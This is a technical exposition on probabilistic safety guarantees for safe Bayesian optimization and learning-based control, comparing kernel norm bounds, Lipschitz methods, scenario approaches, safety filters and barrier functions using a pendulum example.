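| Assumption | Meaning for the pendulum | What an engineer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and its length scale | The margin belongs to the class of functions that the kernel generates | The class is usually broad, but a wrong length scale can exclude the true margin |
| Norm bound B | The margin is not too large or too jagged, as measured by the kernel | Nobody has a reliable way to get this number from engineering knowledge |
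| Lipschitz constant L (in some versions) | One unit of gain changes the margin by at most L | Physics or a detailed simulation sometimes gives a limit |
| Sub-Gaussian noise of scale R | Large measurement errors are at least as rare as for a normal distribution | Repeated tests show the typical error but not the rare large ones |

The first assumption can be restrictive because the guarantee needs a value for the norm. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, call the assumption generally non-restrictive because many kernels generate functions that come arbitrarily close to any continuous function, but a close approximation may have a very large norm. For example, the pendulum's largest lean may switch from one swing to another as the gains change, which puts a kink in the margin. The squared exponential kernel generates only infinitely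 smooth functions, so a kinked margin has no finite norm under it, and the norm of a smooth approximation grows without limit as the approximation improves.

The norm also depends heavily on the kernel. Wenzel and colleagues calculate norms under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function sin(2πx) has norms of 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7. The absolute value of x, which has a kink at zero, has norm 1.5 under the roughest kernel and an infinite norm under the other two. So an engineer has to choose the kernel before choosing B, and a value that worked with one kernel is a poor guide to the right value for another.

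For some kernels, the norm can be understood as a kind of energy that is larger for functions that oscillate quickly. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, review the known ways of writing the norm and find none that turns realistic knowledge of a machine into a numerical upper bound on it.

### Violation rates in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues also measured what happens when the assumptions are wrong, starting with the common practice of fixing the band multiplier β at 2. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and, for each one, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. On average, the band missed part of the true function in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The large standard deviation means the band failed in most data sets for some functions and in very few for others. The theorem's multiplier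 is B plus a term for the noise, so it is always above 10 for these functions.

They then ran SafeOpt for 20 iterations on each of 100 functions with norm 10, repeating the run 10,000 times per function with new noise. Each run started from a safe input. They took the Lipschitz constant from the function itself and added 10 per cent, and they set δ to 0.01 wherever the algorithm used the theorem's band. The last column gives the margin above the threshold at the chosen input, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

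| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Theorem's band, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Theorem's band, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Theorem's band, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

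With B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, the average violation rate was below the 1 per cent that δ allows, so the average alone would not have shown that B was too low. For the worst function, the rate was 13 times that limit. Setting B too high is safe but can prevent exploration. Even with the correct value, three runs in ten never started exploring, and doubling B raised that to two in three.

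These rates depend on the test functions, which had a norm of 10. A multiplier of 2 would have done better on functions with a norm near 1. The experiments therefore show that fixed multipliers can be unsafe, but not how often they fail in real laboratories. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that fixed multipliers have worked in reported applications. They object that safe tuning allows no trial period for finding a good multiplier, because a violation during the trial would do as much damage as one later.

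Choosing the wrong length scale also caused violations. When the model's length scale was four times the true one, which implies a much smoother function, 12.57 per cent of all runs had a violation. Fiedler and colleagues also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function, or 9.4 per cent. One of the two figures must be wrong, because the worst function's violation rate cannot be below the average, but both are about ten times δ. Replacing the correct Matérn kernel with a squared exponential one of the same length scale made almost no difference to the search's performance.

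### Relying on a Lipschitz constant instead

The last row of the table belongs to LoSBO, which Fiedler and colleagues propose as a remedy. It certifies new gains without using the Gaussian process at all. Suppose no reading is off by more than E, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. After a reading y at gains θ, the algorithm certifies all gains θ′ for which

$$y-E-L\,|\theta-\theta'|\ge h$$

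This is SafeOpt's expansion rule with y − E as the lower bound, so the same induction applies. The guarantee has no δ because it holds for every possible data set if E and L are correct.

The Gaussian process only decides which certified gains to test next. A bad kernel or multiplier can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so the engineer can adjust both during the run. But LoSBO loses SafeOpt's theorem about finding the best reachable gains. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they saw no such functions in their experiments.

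Those experiments used an E of twice the true noise limit. With the exact limit, a gain whose margin is just above the threshold can give a reading below it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

The comparison favors LoSBO because its L and E came from the test functions and the simulated noise. The experiments with wrong settings changed the kernel or the length scale but kept L correct. The theorem predicts zero violations when its assumptions hold, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an engineer chose the wrong L.

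Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, call estimating the Lipschitz constant L a delicate problem, and Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues consider it about as difficult as estimating the RKHS norm. They are right as far as data are concerned. The steepest slope between any two tested gains is only a lower limit on L, just as the norm of the smoothest fit is only a lower limit on the true norm. Fiedler and colleagues themselves point out that the experiments needed to estimate L would already have to be safe.

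Their case for L is that engineers can reason about it without data. It is a rate of change in physical units, and a simulator or a calculation may supply a limit, which the engineer has to judge case by case. This works best for margins that change gradually and is much less convincing near the edge of stability. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a constant at every time step. Over 3,000 steps, a constant of 0.999 shrinks the distance to a twentieth, while 1.001 makes it 20 times as large. A tiny change in the gains can produce that difference, so L may be enormous where the safe region ends. A value of L large enough to be correct there would let the search move only slightly beyond the seed.

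### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it from data. The norm of the smoothest function through the measurements rises towards the true norm as data accumulate, but never exceeds it. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, and every method of getting one adds an assumption.

After each experiment, PACSBO, the algorithm of Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, draws thousands of random weighted sums of kernel functions that agree with the readings up to noise. It averages their norms, adds an allowance from Hoeffding's inequality, and uses the result as a minimum for B. A neural network trained on artificial functions provides the initial estimate of B, which the algorithm raises if it is below this minimum. In an example where the true norm was 1, the minimum was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

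The new assumption is that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. The probability 1 − δ refers only to the random draws, with the readings held fixed. With 5,000 draws and δ = 0.1, the allowance is 1.7 per cent of the range of possible norms. More computing time would shrink the allowance but cannot test the assumption. The assumption depends on a limit the user sets on the random weights, so the user still has to guess. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if the true norm is large, the readings are few and the limit is too small. Their theorem covers only the estimate of the norm, and they leave a proof that the whole algorithm is safe to later work.

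*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* supplies that proof by assuming instead that the true norm is one more draw from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, so it is equally likely to take any place when all the norms are ranked. The algorithm draws 1,000 functions, sorts their norms, discards some of the largest and takes the next one as B. With the settings in the experiments, it can discard just under 80. Then, with 99 per cent confidence over the random draws, the chance that B is too small is at most 10 per cent. Tokmak and colleagues extend this to all iterations at once and combine it with an ordinary confidence band that has a δ of 0.01. The whole run is then safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 per cent.

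That probability includes the draw of the true function, but the engineer has one fixed pendulum, which was not drawn from the computer's distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede that this amounts to a Bayesian setting, in which a prior distribution specifies how likely each function is before any data arrive. In a simulated check, the estimate was too small for 2 of 200 functions, well below the permitted 10 per cent. But the test functions were also weighted sums of kernel functions with random centres, so the check favoured the assumption.

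The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested gains. The margin tends to be least smooth where the pendulum becomes unstable, which the search doesn't need to cover, so a local norm can be much smaller than the global one and allow faster exploration. On a real Furuta pendulum, the algorithm ran 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the function's norm without using probability. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and track how fast the norm of the smoothest fit rises. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap shrinks with the grid spacing in a known way, so they can fit a curve and use its limit as the estimate. A second version sums the estimated future increases to give an upper bound. The theory is exact for infinitely fine grids, but applying it to a finite grid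 is partly heuristic, as Wenzel and colleagues say, much like using the central limit theorem on a small sample.

The estimates are very accurate. For sin(2πx) under the middle kernel, the two versions gave 21.190 and 21.288, against a true norm of 21.192. Wenzel and colleagues say that the second version always gave an upper bound, but their results include one exception. For the same function under the roughest kernel, it gave 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. An error that small hardly matters in practice, but it confirms that the second version gives an estimate and doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

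The method's drawback is that it needs safe, noise-free readings over the whole domain, up to 513 of them in one dimension and 6,561 in two. Someone tuning a real pendulum with 20 experiments would not have such data. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate, such as a slow, optimisation-based controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation. For a simulated chemical reactor, it estimated a norm of 46. Wenzel and colleagues used this estimate in an error bound for an approximation built from 50 points and found no violations of the bound on a grid of 10,000 points.

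### The scenario approach

Tokmak and colleagues take the idea of random draws further in two other papers, using the scenario approach to enclose draws of the noise or of the whole function. The simplest case is a sensor whose noise a computer can imitate. The computer draws m errors and records the largest in magnitude. The chance that a new error from the same distribution exceeds the record depends on the draws, but

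$$\Pr_{\text{draws}}\big[\Pr_{\text{new error}}[\text{exceeds the record}]>\nu\big]\le(1-\nu)^m$$

This is the same formula as for clean trials. With a violation probability ν of 0.1 and a confidence parameter of 0.001, 66 draws are enough. A computer takes almost no time to make these draws, whereas clean trials of a real pendulum take hours. The formula holds for any distribution the computer can sample, even a heavy-tailed one, provided the real errors follow that distribution.

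When the unknown is a function, the computer draws many candidates that agree with the readings and takes the smallest and largest value at each set of gains. These values form a tube that contains all the draws and should also contain the true function, if that is another draw. A tube over 1,000 grid points has 2,000 bounds to determine, so the standard formula requires 21,338 draws. In their April 2026 pendulum study, discussed earlier, Tokmak and colleagues found that only 41 of those draws touched the edge of the tube. A refinement called wait-and-judge counts the draws that touch the edge and uses that count in place of 2,000. It reached the same guarantee with a final set of 674 draws, and 1,877 in all, and the resulting tube was narrower over most of the domain.

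This approach needs no norm bound or Lipschitz constant, so it also works for functions with jumps, as long as the random functions have similar jumps. It instead assumes that the true function follows the same distribution as the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues build each random function by drawing random coefficients, subtracting simulated noise from the readings, and adjusting the coefficients as little as possible to fit the result. They note that the resulting distribution generally differs from the Bayesian posterior, which probability theory would derive from the prior and the data. Even an engineer with the right prior would therefore need the separate assumption that the true function follows the adjusted distribution.

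The experiment tuned two controller gains on a real Furuta pendulum, using a grid of 10,201 candidates. The constraints required the arm to stay within 90 degrees and the pole within 45 degrees of upright. At each of 20 iterations, with confidence 0.999 over the draws, the chosen gains were safe with probability at least 0.9. No violation occurred, and the pendulum swayed much less with the tuned controller than with the original.

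The theorem did not predict this clean run, because a failure probability of 0.1 per iteration adds up to a vacuous bound over 20 iterations. The run is also weak evidence of safety, since a controller that failed independently 10 per cent of the time at each iteration would still get through all 20 without a failure 12 per cent of the time. The prior behind the tube, with a length scale of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for the coefficients, was chosen rather than measured, and the study leaves the effect of a wrong choice to future work.

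### Every function in a class, or the average over a prior

The band of Chowdhury and Gopalan and the scenario tube give different kinds of guarantee. Write π for the prior distribution over margins g. A worst-case guarantee and a prior-averaged one read

$$\Pr_{\text{noise}}[\text{violation}\mid g]\le\delta\ \ \text{for every } g \text{ with } \|g\|\le B,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{g\sim\pi}\Big[\Pr_{\text{noise}}[\text{violation}\mid g]\Big]\le\nu$$

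A prior-averaged ν of 0.1 is compatible with one pendulum in ten failing every time. How much this matters depends on the user. A manufacturer who tunes thousands of similar machines can compare the prior with machines already measured, and may care most about the average failure rate. An engineer with one machine has one fixed function, which is why Wenzel and colleagues argue that the worst-case view is often more appropriate in control. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues reply that a tight norm bound also assumes prior knowledge of the function. This is a fair point, because the worst-case guarantee covers every function in a class, but someone has to choose that class.

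The two also fail differently when the assumption is wrong. Suppose the true norm exceeds the assumed B. The proof of the confidence band still holds with the true norm in place of B, so with probability 1 − δ

$$g(\theta)\ \ge\ \text{lower bound}(\theta)-\big(\|g\|-B\big)\,\sigma(\theta)$$

If B is 1, the true norm is 2 and σ is 0.2 at some gains, the margin at those gains can be at most 0.2 below the stated bound. An engineer who suspects that B is a little too small can therefore protect the machine by raising the safety threshold. For a prior-averaged guarantee, the violation probability is at most rν if no set of functions is more than r times as likely in the real population of machines as under the prior. With ν = 0.1 and r = 5, this bound is 0.5. For a single fixed function, no finite r exists under a continuous prior.

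### What heavy-tailed noise does

The remaining assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) lists cases where this fails or is doubtful, including network delays and measurements from radar or laser scanners. Noise can also depend on the gains, so that repeated tests of a calm seed controller understate the errors at other gains.

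Suppose the engineer has one reading of the margin and subtracts R√(2 ln(1/δ)) to get a lower bound. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale R, the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. The table compares normal noise of standard deviation R with noise from a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but heavier tails. The last two columns give the actual probability that the lower bound is above the true margin.

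| Allowed probability δ | Amount subtracted | Normal noise | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 R | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 0.0025 | 3.5 R | 0.0003 | 0.0046 |
| 0.000003 | 5.0 R | 0.0000002 | 0.0016 |

At δ = 0.05 the bound still holds, because the formula is conservative enough to cover the heavier tail. When 20 iterations split a δ of 0.05 equally, each gets 0.0025, and the true error probability is nearly twice that. Under the quadratic schedule, iteration 100 gets 0.000003, and the true probability is about 500 times that. The schedule's shares have a finite sum, but the true error probabilities shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. If each iteration relied on one fresh reading, false bounds would keep occurring for as long as the run continued.

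The supermartingale proofs fail for the same reason. They require the expected value of exp(λε) to be finite, but for this noise it is infinite for every λ other than zero, so no choice of R makes the proofs valid. Testing the sensor beforehand would probably not reveal the problem, because 20 trial readings would include an error larger than five standard deviations only about 6 per cent of the time.

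LoSBO's guarantee can fail too, because it assumes that every reading is accurate to within E. Normal noise is unbounded, so the engineer has to choose E. With E = 3R, the chance that a reading is too high by more than E is 0.00135, so the chance of at least one such reading in 20 is at most 2.7 per cent. With the heavy-tailed noise in the table, that chance is up to 14 per cent. One such reading can lead LoSBO to certify unsafe gains, which then stay certified for the rest of the run.

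Tokmak and colleagues propose the scenario approach for this problem. They draw errors from the assumed noise distribution at each iteration, and the band uses the largest error from each iteration in place of R. They divide the confidence parameter over iterations by the quadratic schedule. With ν = 0.1, a total confidence parameter of 0.001 and one measured quantity, the first iteration needs 71 draws and the twentieth needs 128.

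The resulting band is wide because the multiplier adds the squares of all the records as if every error were as large as its limit. For 20 readings with normal noise, the noise part of the multiplier can reach roughly 12R. In the earlier worked example, the sub-Gaussian theorem gave 5.3R.

The proof also goes from separate bounds on the errors to a bound on their sum without accounting for how the chances of failure combine. Each record has its own chance ν of being exceeded, and the schedule divides only the confidence parameter. The band at iteration 20 uses 20 records, so with ν = 0.1 and independent errors, the chance that at least one error exceeds its record can be as high as 88 per cent. The band can still hold when this happens, because only the sum of squares matters and most errors are far below their records. Even so, an engineer who wants the stated probability should use a smaller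 ν. The method also assumes that the RKHS norm is known.

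## Failure probabilities along a single rollout

Earlier sections mostly treated a rollout as one experiment with one outcome. But a 30-second rollout of the pendulum contains 3,000 torque commands, and each could go wrong. Whether the failure probability grows with the number of time steps depends on the kind of uncertainty the engineer faces.

### Fixed unknowns and fresh disturbances

Suppose the engineer does not know the exact weight at the end of the pole. The weight never changes, so a model that is correct about it at the first time step is also correct at the last. If the model has a 0.05 chance of being wrong, that chance is still 0.05 after 100,000 steps. Each time step, however, brings a new draught. If each draught independently has a 0.0001 chance of knocking the pole past its limit, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − 0.9999^T. The last column of the table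 assumes that a wrong model always leads to a failure.

| Time steps | Model wrong | At least one bad draught | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.99995 | almost 1 |

The chance of a wrong model therefore enters the total once, like δ in the earlier δ + Tε, and the chance of a bad draw enters at every step, like ε.

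An unknown counts as fixed only while it keeps the same value. For example, a robot that picks up a new object has a new unknown weight. If the model is wrong for 5 per cent of objects, a robot that moves 20 unrelated objects will have a wrong model at least once with probability 0.64.

Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty can make a planner overconfident. Suppose an unknown weight makes a robot overshoot by 1 cm at every step. After 100 steps it is 100 cm from where the model predicted. If the planner treats the error as independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, it expects the errors to partly cancel and predicts a typical deviation of only 10 cm. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma et al., 2020) makes this criticism of an earlier planning method, which replaced the unknown parameters with a random process with independent increments.

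### One confidence set for the whole task

Lew and colleagues study robots that must reach a goal without hitting anything, such as a free-flying spacecraft carrying a payload of unknown mass. The robot's next state is the sum of a known physical model, an unknown term that depends on the payload, and a random disturbance. The payload stays the same throughout the task.

Before the robot starts, the method trains a neural network on simulated or recorded motion with many payloads. The network produces a set of features of the robot's state and action. For a new payload, the unknown term is a weighted sum of these features. Only the weights, written θ, change while the robot operates, so learning about the payload is a linear regression.

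After each stretch of motion, the method computes a confidence set for θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these sets contains θ, by the same kind of supermartingale argument as for confidence sequences. For a robot with n state variables, Lew and colleagues divide δ into 2n equal shares, two for each variable. One covers the chance that the payload is unusual compared with those in training, and the other covers unlucky measurement noise. With six state variables and a δ of 0.05, each share is 0.0042, however long the rollout lasts.

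The next step uses the confidence set to predict where the robot could go. The reachable set at step k contains every state the robot could be in after k planned actions, for any θ in the confidence set and any allowed sequence of disturbances. Each possible trajectory has a single, constant θ, so some errors cancel. Suppose the spacecraft accelerates at 0.1 m/s² for five seconds and then brakes equally hard for five seconds. If the payload is lighter than expected, so that all accelerations are 10 per cent larger, the spacecraft still comes to rest, but 25 cm too far along. A planner that let the error change at every step would have to allow for strong acceleration followed by weak braking, which would leave the spacecraft drifting at 0.1 m/s.

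The robot starts inside a safe region, where a known simple controller can keep it for any payload and any allowed disturbance. This region is the safe seed. The robot then repeats two steps:

1. It looks for a plan whose reachable sets avoid all obstacles and end inside the goal. If it finds one, it carries out the plan.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a plan whose reachable sets avoid all obstacles and end back in the safe region. Among such plans it prefers those that pass through states where the model is most uncertain. It carries out the plan and updates the confidence set.

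The safety proof is an induction like SafeOpt's, with plans in place of gains. If every confidence set contains the true θ, the reachable sets contain the robot's actual path, so a plan whose reachable sets avoid the obstacles keeps the robot clear of them. An exploration plan also ends in the safe region, where the robot always has another plan because it can use the simple controller for one step. As with SafeOpt, δ counts only once, however many plans the robot carries out. The bound on its failure probability is still δ even if the robot explores indefinitely because an obstacle blocks the only path to the goal.

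The theorem assumes that the features can represent the true motion exactly, though Lew and colleagues note that a small error would only enlarge the confidence sets. It also assumes that the initial confidence set, before any data, contains the true θ for at least a stated fraction of payloads. This part of the guarantee is an average over the payloads in the training distribution, like the prior-averaged guarantees in the previous section. Finally, the theorem assumes complete reachable sets, but the implementation estimates them from a finite sample of possible trajectories, which can miss extreme states.

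### Why the noise costs no probability

Lew and colleagues allow a new disturbance at every step, but the bound does not grow with time because they assume that every disturbance stays within a known range. The reachable sets account for the whole range, so no disturbance within it can push the robot out of them. This makes the plan cautious, since it must leave room for the worst disturbance at every step.

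If the disturbance has no firm limit, any range the engineer chooses will leave out some values. Suppose the noise is normal and the engineer sets the limit at four standard deviations. A disturbance exceeds this limit with probability 0.000063 per step, so the chance that at least one does over 10,000 steps is 0.47. With a limit of six standard deviations, the chance falls to 0.00002. The engineer can therefore make this risk negligible by allowing for disturbances 1.5 times as large. This works only because normal tails are so thin. For the heavy-tailed noise in the previous section, with the same standard deviation, a disturbance exceeds six standard deviations with probability 0.0019 per step, so at least one almost certainly will over 10,000 steps.

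After an oversized disturbance, the theorem no longer applies to the rest of the task. The robot may still avoid a collision, for example if it is far from any obstacle.

### Plans that always include a way back

Lew and colleagues' robot commits to a whole plan before it measures the result. Many controllers instead use model predictive control, in which they plan a short trajectory, carry out only the first action, and plan again from the new state. A safety proof for such a controller has to account for the possibility that it finds no safe plan at some time step.

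Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues solve this in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* by keeping the old plan. They assume a safe region and a backup controller that, once it takes over inside the region, keeps the system from ever breaking a constraint. For a car, the region might be a narrow band in the middle of the lane, with a simple steering rule as the backup. Each plan consists of T actions, and the predicted states must satisfy all constraints and end in the safe region.

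Suppose a plan has three actions, a₀, a₁ and a₂. The controller applies a₀ and then tries to make a new plan, which it follows if it finds one. Otherwise, it applies a₁ and tries again. If it still finds no new plan, it applies a₂, which brings the system into the safe region, and then hands over to the backup controller. The system therefore always has a complete route to safety.

A Gaussian process estimates the part of the motion that the physical model gets wrong. Koller and colleagues start from the current state and compute, for each later step, an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in. The ellipsoid grows at each step because of the width of the confidence band and because the model error may differ between states in the ellipsoid. With one state variable, a band of ±0.01 and a model error that changes by at most 0.1 per unit, the half-width r follows

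$$r_{k+1}=r_k+0.01+0.1\,r_k$$

The half-width is 0.16 after 10 steps, 0.57 after 20 and 11.6 after 50, which is far too wide to plan with. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with feedback, so each planned action includes a correction for deviations from the predicted path. If the correction removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, the half-width stays below about 0.1. The ellipsoids account for any model error within the band at every step, so the cancellation in the spacecraft example does not shrink them.

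The theorem bounds by δ the chance that a violation ever occurs. Koller and colleagues prove it by induction over time steps. If the current plan is safe and the controller finds no new one, the rest of the current plan is still safe and ends where the backup controller can take over. If the controller finds a new plan, that plan is safe too. The confidence intervals hold jointly for all plans and all data sets, so each step does not add another δ, even though the inductive hypothesis is stated as the previous controller being safe with probability 1 − δ.

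The system's motion is deterministic, and only the measurements used for learning are noisy. Koller and colleagues explain that a safe region and backup controller are difficult to design for a randomly disturbed system. With normally distributed disturbances, no controller can satisfy their assumption, because each step has some chance of pushing the system out of any bounded region.

### Safety filters

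The same idea can protect a system from a controller that does not account for safety. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) places a filter between a learning algorithm and the machine. At each step the algorithm proposes an action. The filter applies it unchanged if a plan that starts with that action leads safely to a trusted set of states. Otherwise it applies the closest action for which such a plan exists. If no plan of the full length exists, the filter looks for one that is a step shorter, then two steps shorter, until the system reaches the trusted set. The proposed actions can come from any type of learning algorithm or from a human operator.

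The unknown here is a fixed parameter of the motion. The filter plans with its best estimate of this parameter, and the real system drifts from the plan, so the filter tightens the constraints for later steps to leave room for the drift. In a simulated pendulum example, 0 degrees means the pole is hanging straight down, the angle must stay between −90 and 190 degrees, and plans are 50 steps, or one second, long. With the chosen settings, the tightening formula shrinks the permitted range proportionally, to 1.2 per cent of its original size at the last step. Each full-length plan must therefore end with the pole almost still, between about −1 and 2 degrees.

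Wabersich and Zeilinger require all constraints to hold at every step of a rollout with a chosen joint probability, which is 0.95 in their pole swing-up example. Without their filter, a learning algorithm learned to swing the pole upright but went well past the limits along the way. With a filter based on 10 data points, the same algorithm moved cautiously. With 18,000, it completed the swing-up within the limits.

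The 0.95 is less secure than it looks for two reasons. The theorem needs an error region that is correct at all states and actions together, but this example uses the usual 95 per cent region for a single state and action. For a model with four fitted quantities in each of two equations, a simple region that covers all states and actions at once is 1.6 times as wide. The experiment also updates the model after every episode, and each update gives a new region with its own chance of being wrong. A guarantee for the whole run of 120 episodes would need regions that are all valid together, as in a confidence sequence.

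In a second simulation, a quadrotor learned to approach a landing spot close to the ground. Without the filter, it touched the ground repeatedly. With the filter, at a required probability of 0.9, it met every constraint in all 240 episodes. These are not 240 independent tests of the guarantee, because the quadrotor's parameters were the same each time. If the model was good enough in the first episode, it was probably good enough in the rest.

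Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that a user might accept a lower probability of safety while the system explores and demand a higher one for long-term operation. The risks of the two phases still add up, so with safety probabilities of 0.8 during exploration and 0.99 afterwards, the chance of a violation in at least one phase can be as high as 0.21.

Koller and colleagues raise a different objection, that filters can hurt performance. For example, a system might be able to stay where it is or move one place left or right. The left position has the best score but is forbidden, and the right position has the second-best. A learner that ignores the constraint always proposes left. The filter replaces this with the closest safe action, which is to stay, so the system never moves, although going right would be safe and score higher. Koller and colleagues avoid this by planning the task and the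 way back to safety together, with both plans sharing the first action. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead penalise the learner whenever the filter changes its action, so that it learns to propose safe actions.

The table compares the three theorems to per-step chance constraints, which Lew et al. and Koller et al. both describe as the usual approach in predictive control.

| Method | Fixed unknown | Fresh disturbance | What the probability covers |
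|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step chance constraints | Varies | Often unbounded | A violation at each step separately |
| Lew and colleagues | Effect of the payload | Within a known range | Any violation during the whole task |
| Koller and colleagues | Error of the physical model | None | Any violation at any time |
| Wabersich and Zeilinger | Parameters of the motion | None | Any violation during a rollout of stated length |

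All three theorems therefore give a joint guarantee, but none of them has to pay for a disturbance that could be arbitrarily large.

### Dividing the risk among time steps

When disturbances are unbounded, the simplest approach is to divide the allowed failure probability among the time steps, as Lu and colleagues did for the data centre. Suppose a planner must keep a normally distributed quantity below a limit, with a total failure probability of 0.05. For a single step, the predicted value must be at least 1.6 standard deviations below the limit. With equal shares, this margin grows to 3.3 standard deviations over 100 steps and 4.2 over 3,000 steps.

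Equal shares waste some of the allowance if most steps are far from danger. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps and only 10 of them pass through a narrow doorway. Equal shares give each step 0.0005 and require 3.3 standard deviations of clearance everywhere. If each doorway step gets 0.0049 instead, it requires only 2.6 standard deviations. The other 90 steps share the remaining 0.001 and require 4.2 standard deviations, which an open room has space for.

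A division over time steps can be much stricter than the real risk requires. To see this, suppose that a controller removes a tenth of the pendulum's lean at every step, and a normally distributed gust with a standard deviation of 1 degree then adds to what is left:

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+w_t$$

The lean settles to a standard deviation of 2.3 degrees, so the 15-degree limit is 6.5 standard deviations away. The chance of exceeding it at any given step is at most 6 × 10⁻¹¹. Suppose the engineer does not know how long the machine will run and uses the quadratic schedule for δ = 0.05. After about 22,000 steps, or less than four minutes, the failure probability allowed at each step falls below 6 × 10⁻¹¹. A planner that enforced the schedule would then reject this controller, although the chance of any failure up to that point is at most 0.0000014.

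### The barrier function bound

A division over time steps also requires the engineer to know how likely each state is at every step, which is difficult for a system with complicated motion. A barrier function, the probabilistic counterpart of the barrier certificate used in worst-case proofs, avoids this. It is a function B of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state. Suppose that, from every safe state, its expected value rises by at most c in one time step:

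$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_{t+1})\mid x_t\big]\le B(x_t)+c$$

Then the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps, starting from x₀, satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps})\le B(x_0)+c\,T$$

The proof applies Ville's inequality to M_t = B(x_t) + c(T − t), with the process stopped if the system becomes unsafe. At each step, B rises by at most c in expectation and c(T − t) falls by exactly c, so M_t is a supermartingale. It is also never negative, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value, B(x₀) + cT. If the system is unsafe at step t, B is at least 1 and so is M_t, so the probability that the system becomes unsafe within T steps is also at most B(x₀) + cT.

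For the pendulum, a natural choice is B(x) = x²/225, which is zero when the pole is upright and 1 at a lean of 15 degrees. The expected value of x² after one step is 0.81x² + 1, so B rises in expectation by at most c = 1/225, or 0.0044, per step. If the pole starts at x = 0, the bound on the failure probability is 0.44 after 100 steps and vacuous from 225 steps on.

A barrier that rises much more steeply near the limit gives a far better result:

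$$B(x)=\exp\!\big(0.065\,(x^2-225)\big)$$

B is also 1 at 15 degrees, but only 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ at zero. For normally distributed gusts with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the expected rise in B is largest when the pole is upright, where it is 7.2 per cent of B(0), so c is 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. The last row of the table uses the per-step probability of 6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is available here only because the system is so simple.

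| Method | 100 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier x²/225 | 0.44 | 13 (vacuous) |
| Exponential barrier | 0.000004 | 0.0001 |
| Union bound with per-step probabilities | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two barriers give different bounds because the exponential one assumes more about the gusts. The quadratic barrier uses only their mean and standard deviation, so its bound also holds for the heavy-tailed noise. Under that noise, the exponential barrier has an infinite expected value, so no finite c exists. The quadratic barrier's pessimistic bound is partly justified, because heavy-tailed gusts with the same standard deviation have a 31 per cent chance of exceeding 15 degrees at least once in 3,000 steps.

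### When the barrier comes from data

An engineer who does not know how the system moves must check the condition on B with data, and the data may be misleading. This adds a δ for the whole check. If the engineer establishes the condition with confidence 1 − δ, the total becomes

$$\Pr(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps})\le\delta+B(x_0)+c\,T$$

The δ is added once, but any error allowance in the estimate of c is added at every step, which can make a purely statistical check impractical. Suppose the engineer divides the pendulum's range of leans into 1,000 test states, observes many next states from each one, and averages the values of B, capped at 1. With a total δ of 0.01, each test state gets 0.00001. For the allowance to add no more than 0.01 over 3,000 steps, it must be at most 0.0000033 per step. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 500 billion observations at each test state.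 Even if every observed value were zero, the rule for clean trials would require 3.5 million observations per test state. The engineer would also need a further argument to cover the leans between the test states.

Knowing the form of the noise makes a useful bound much easier to obtain. Suppose the engineer knows that the gusts are normal with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the only unknown is the fixed factor, whose true value is 0.9. Suppose also that the data give a 99 per cent confidence interval for the factor of 0.88 to 0.92. A slightly flatter barrier, with 0.05 in place of 0.065, satisfies the condition for every factor in that interval, with c = 7 × 10⁻⁷. For a rollout of 3,000 steps, B(x₀) + cT is 0.0021, and adding δ = 0.01 gives a bound of about 0.012 on the failure probability.

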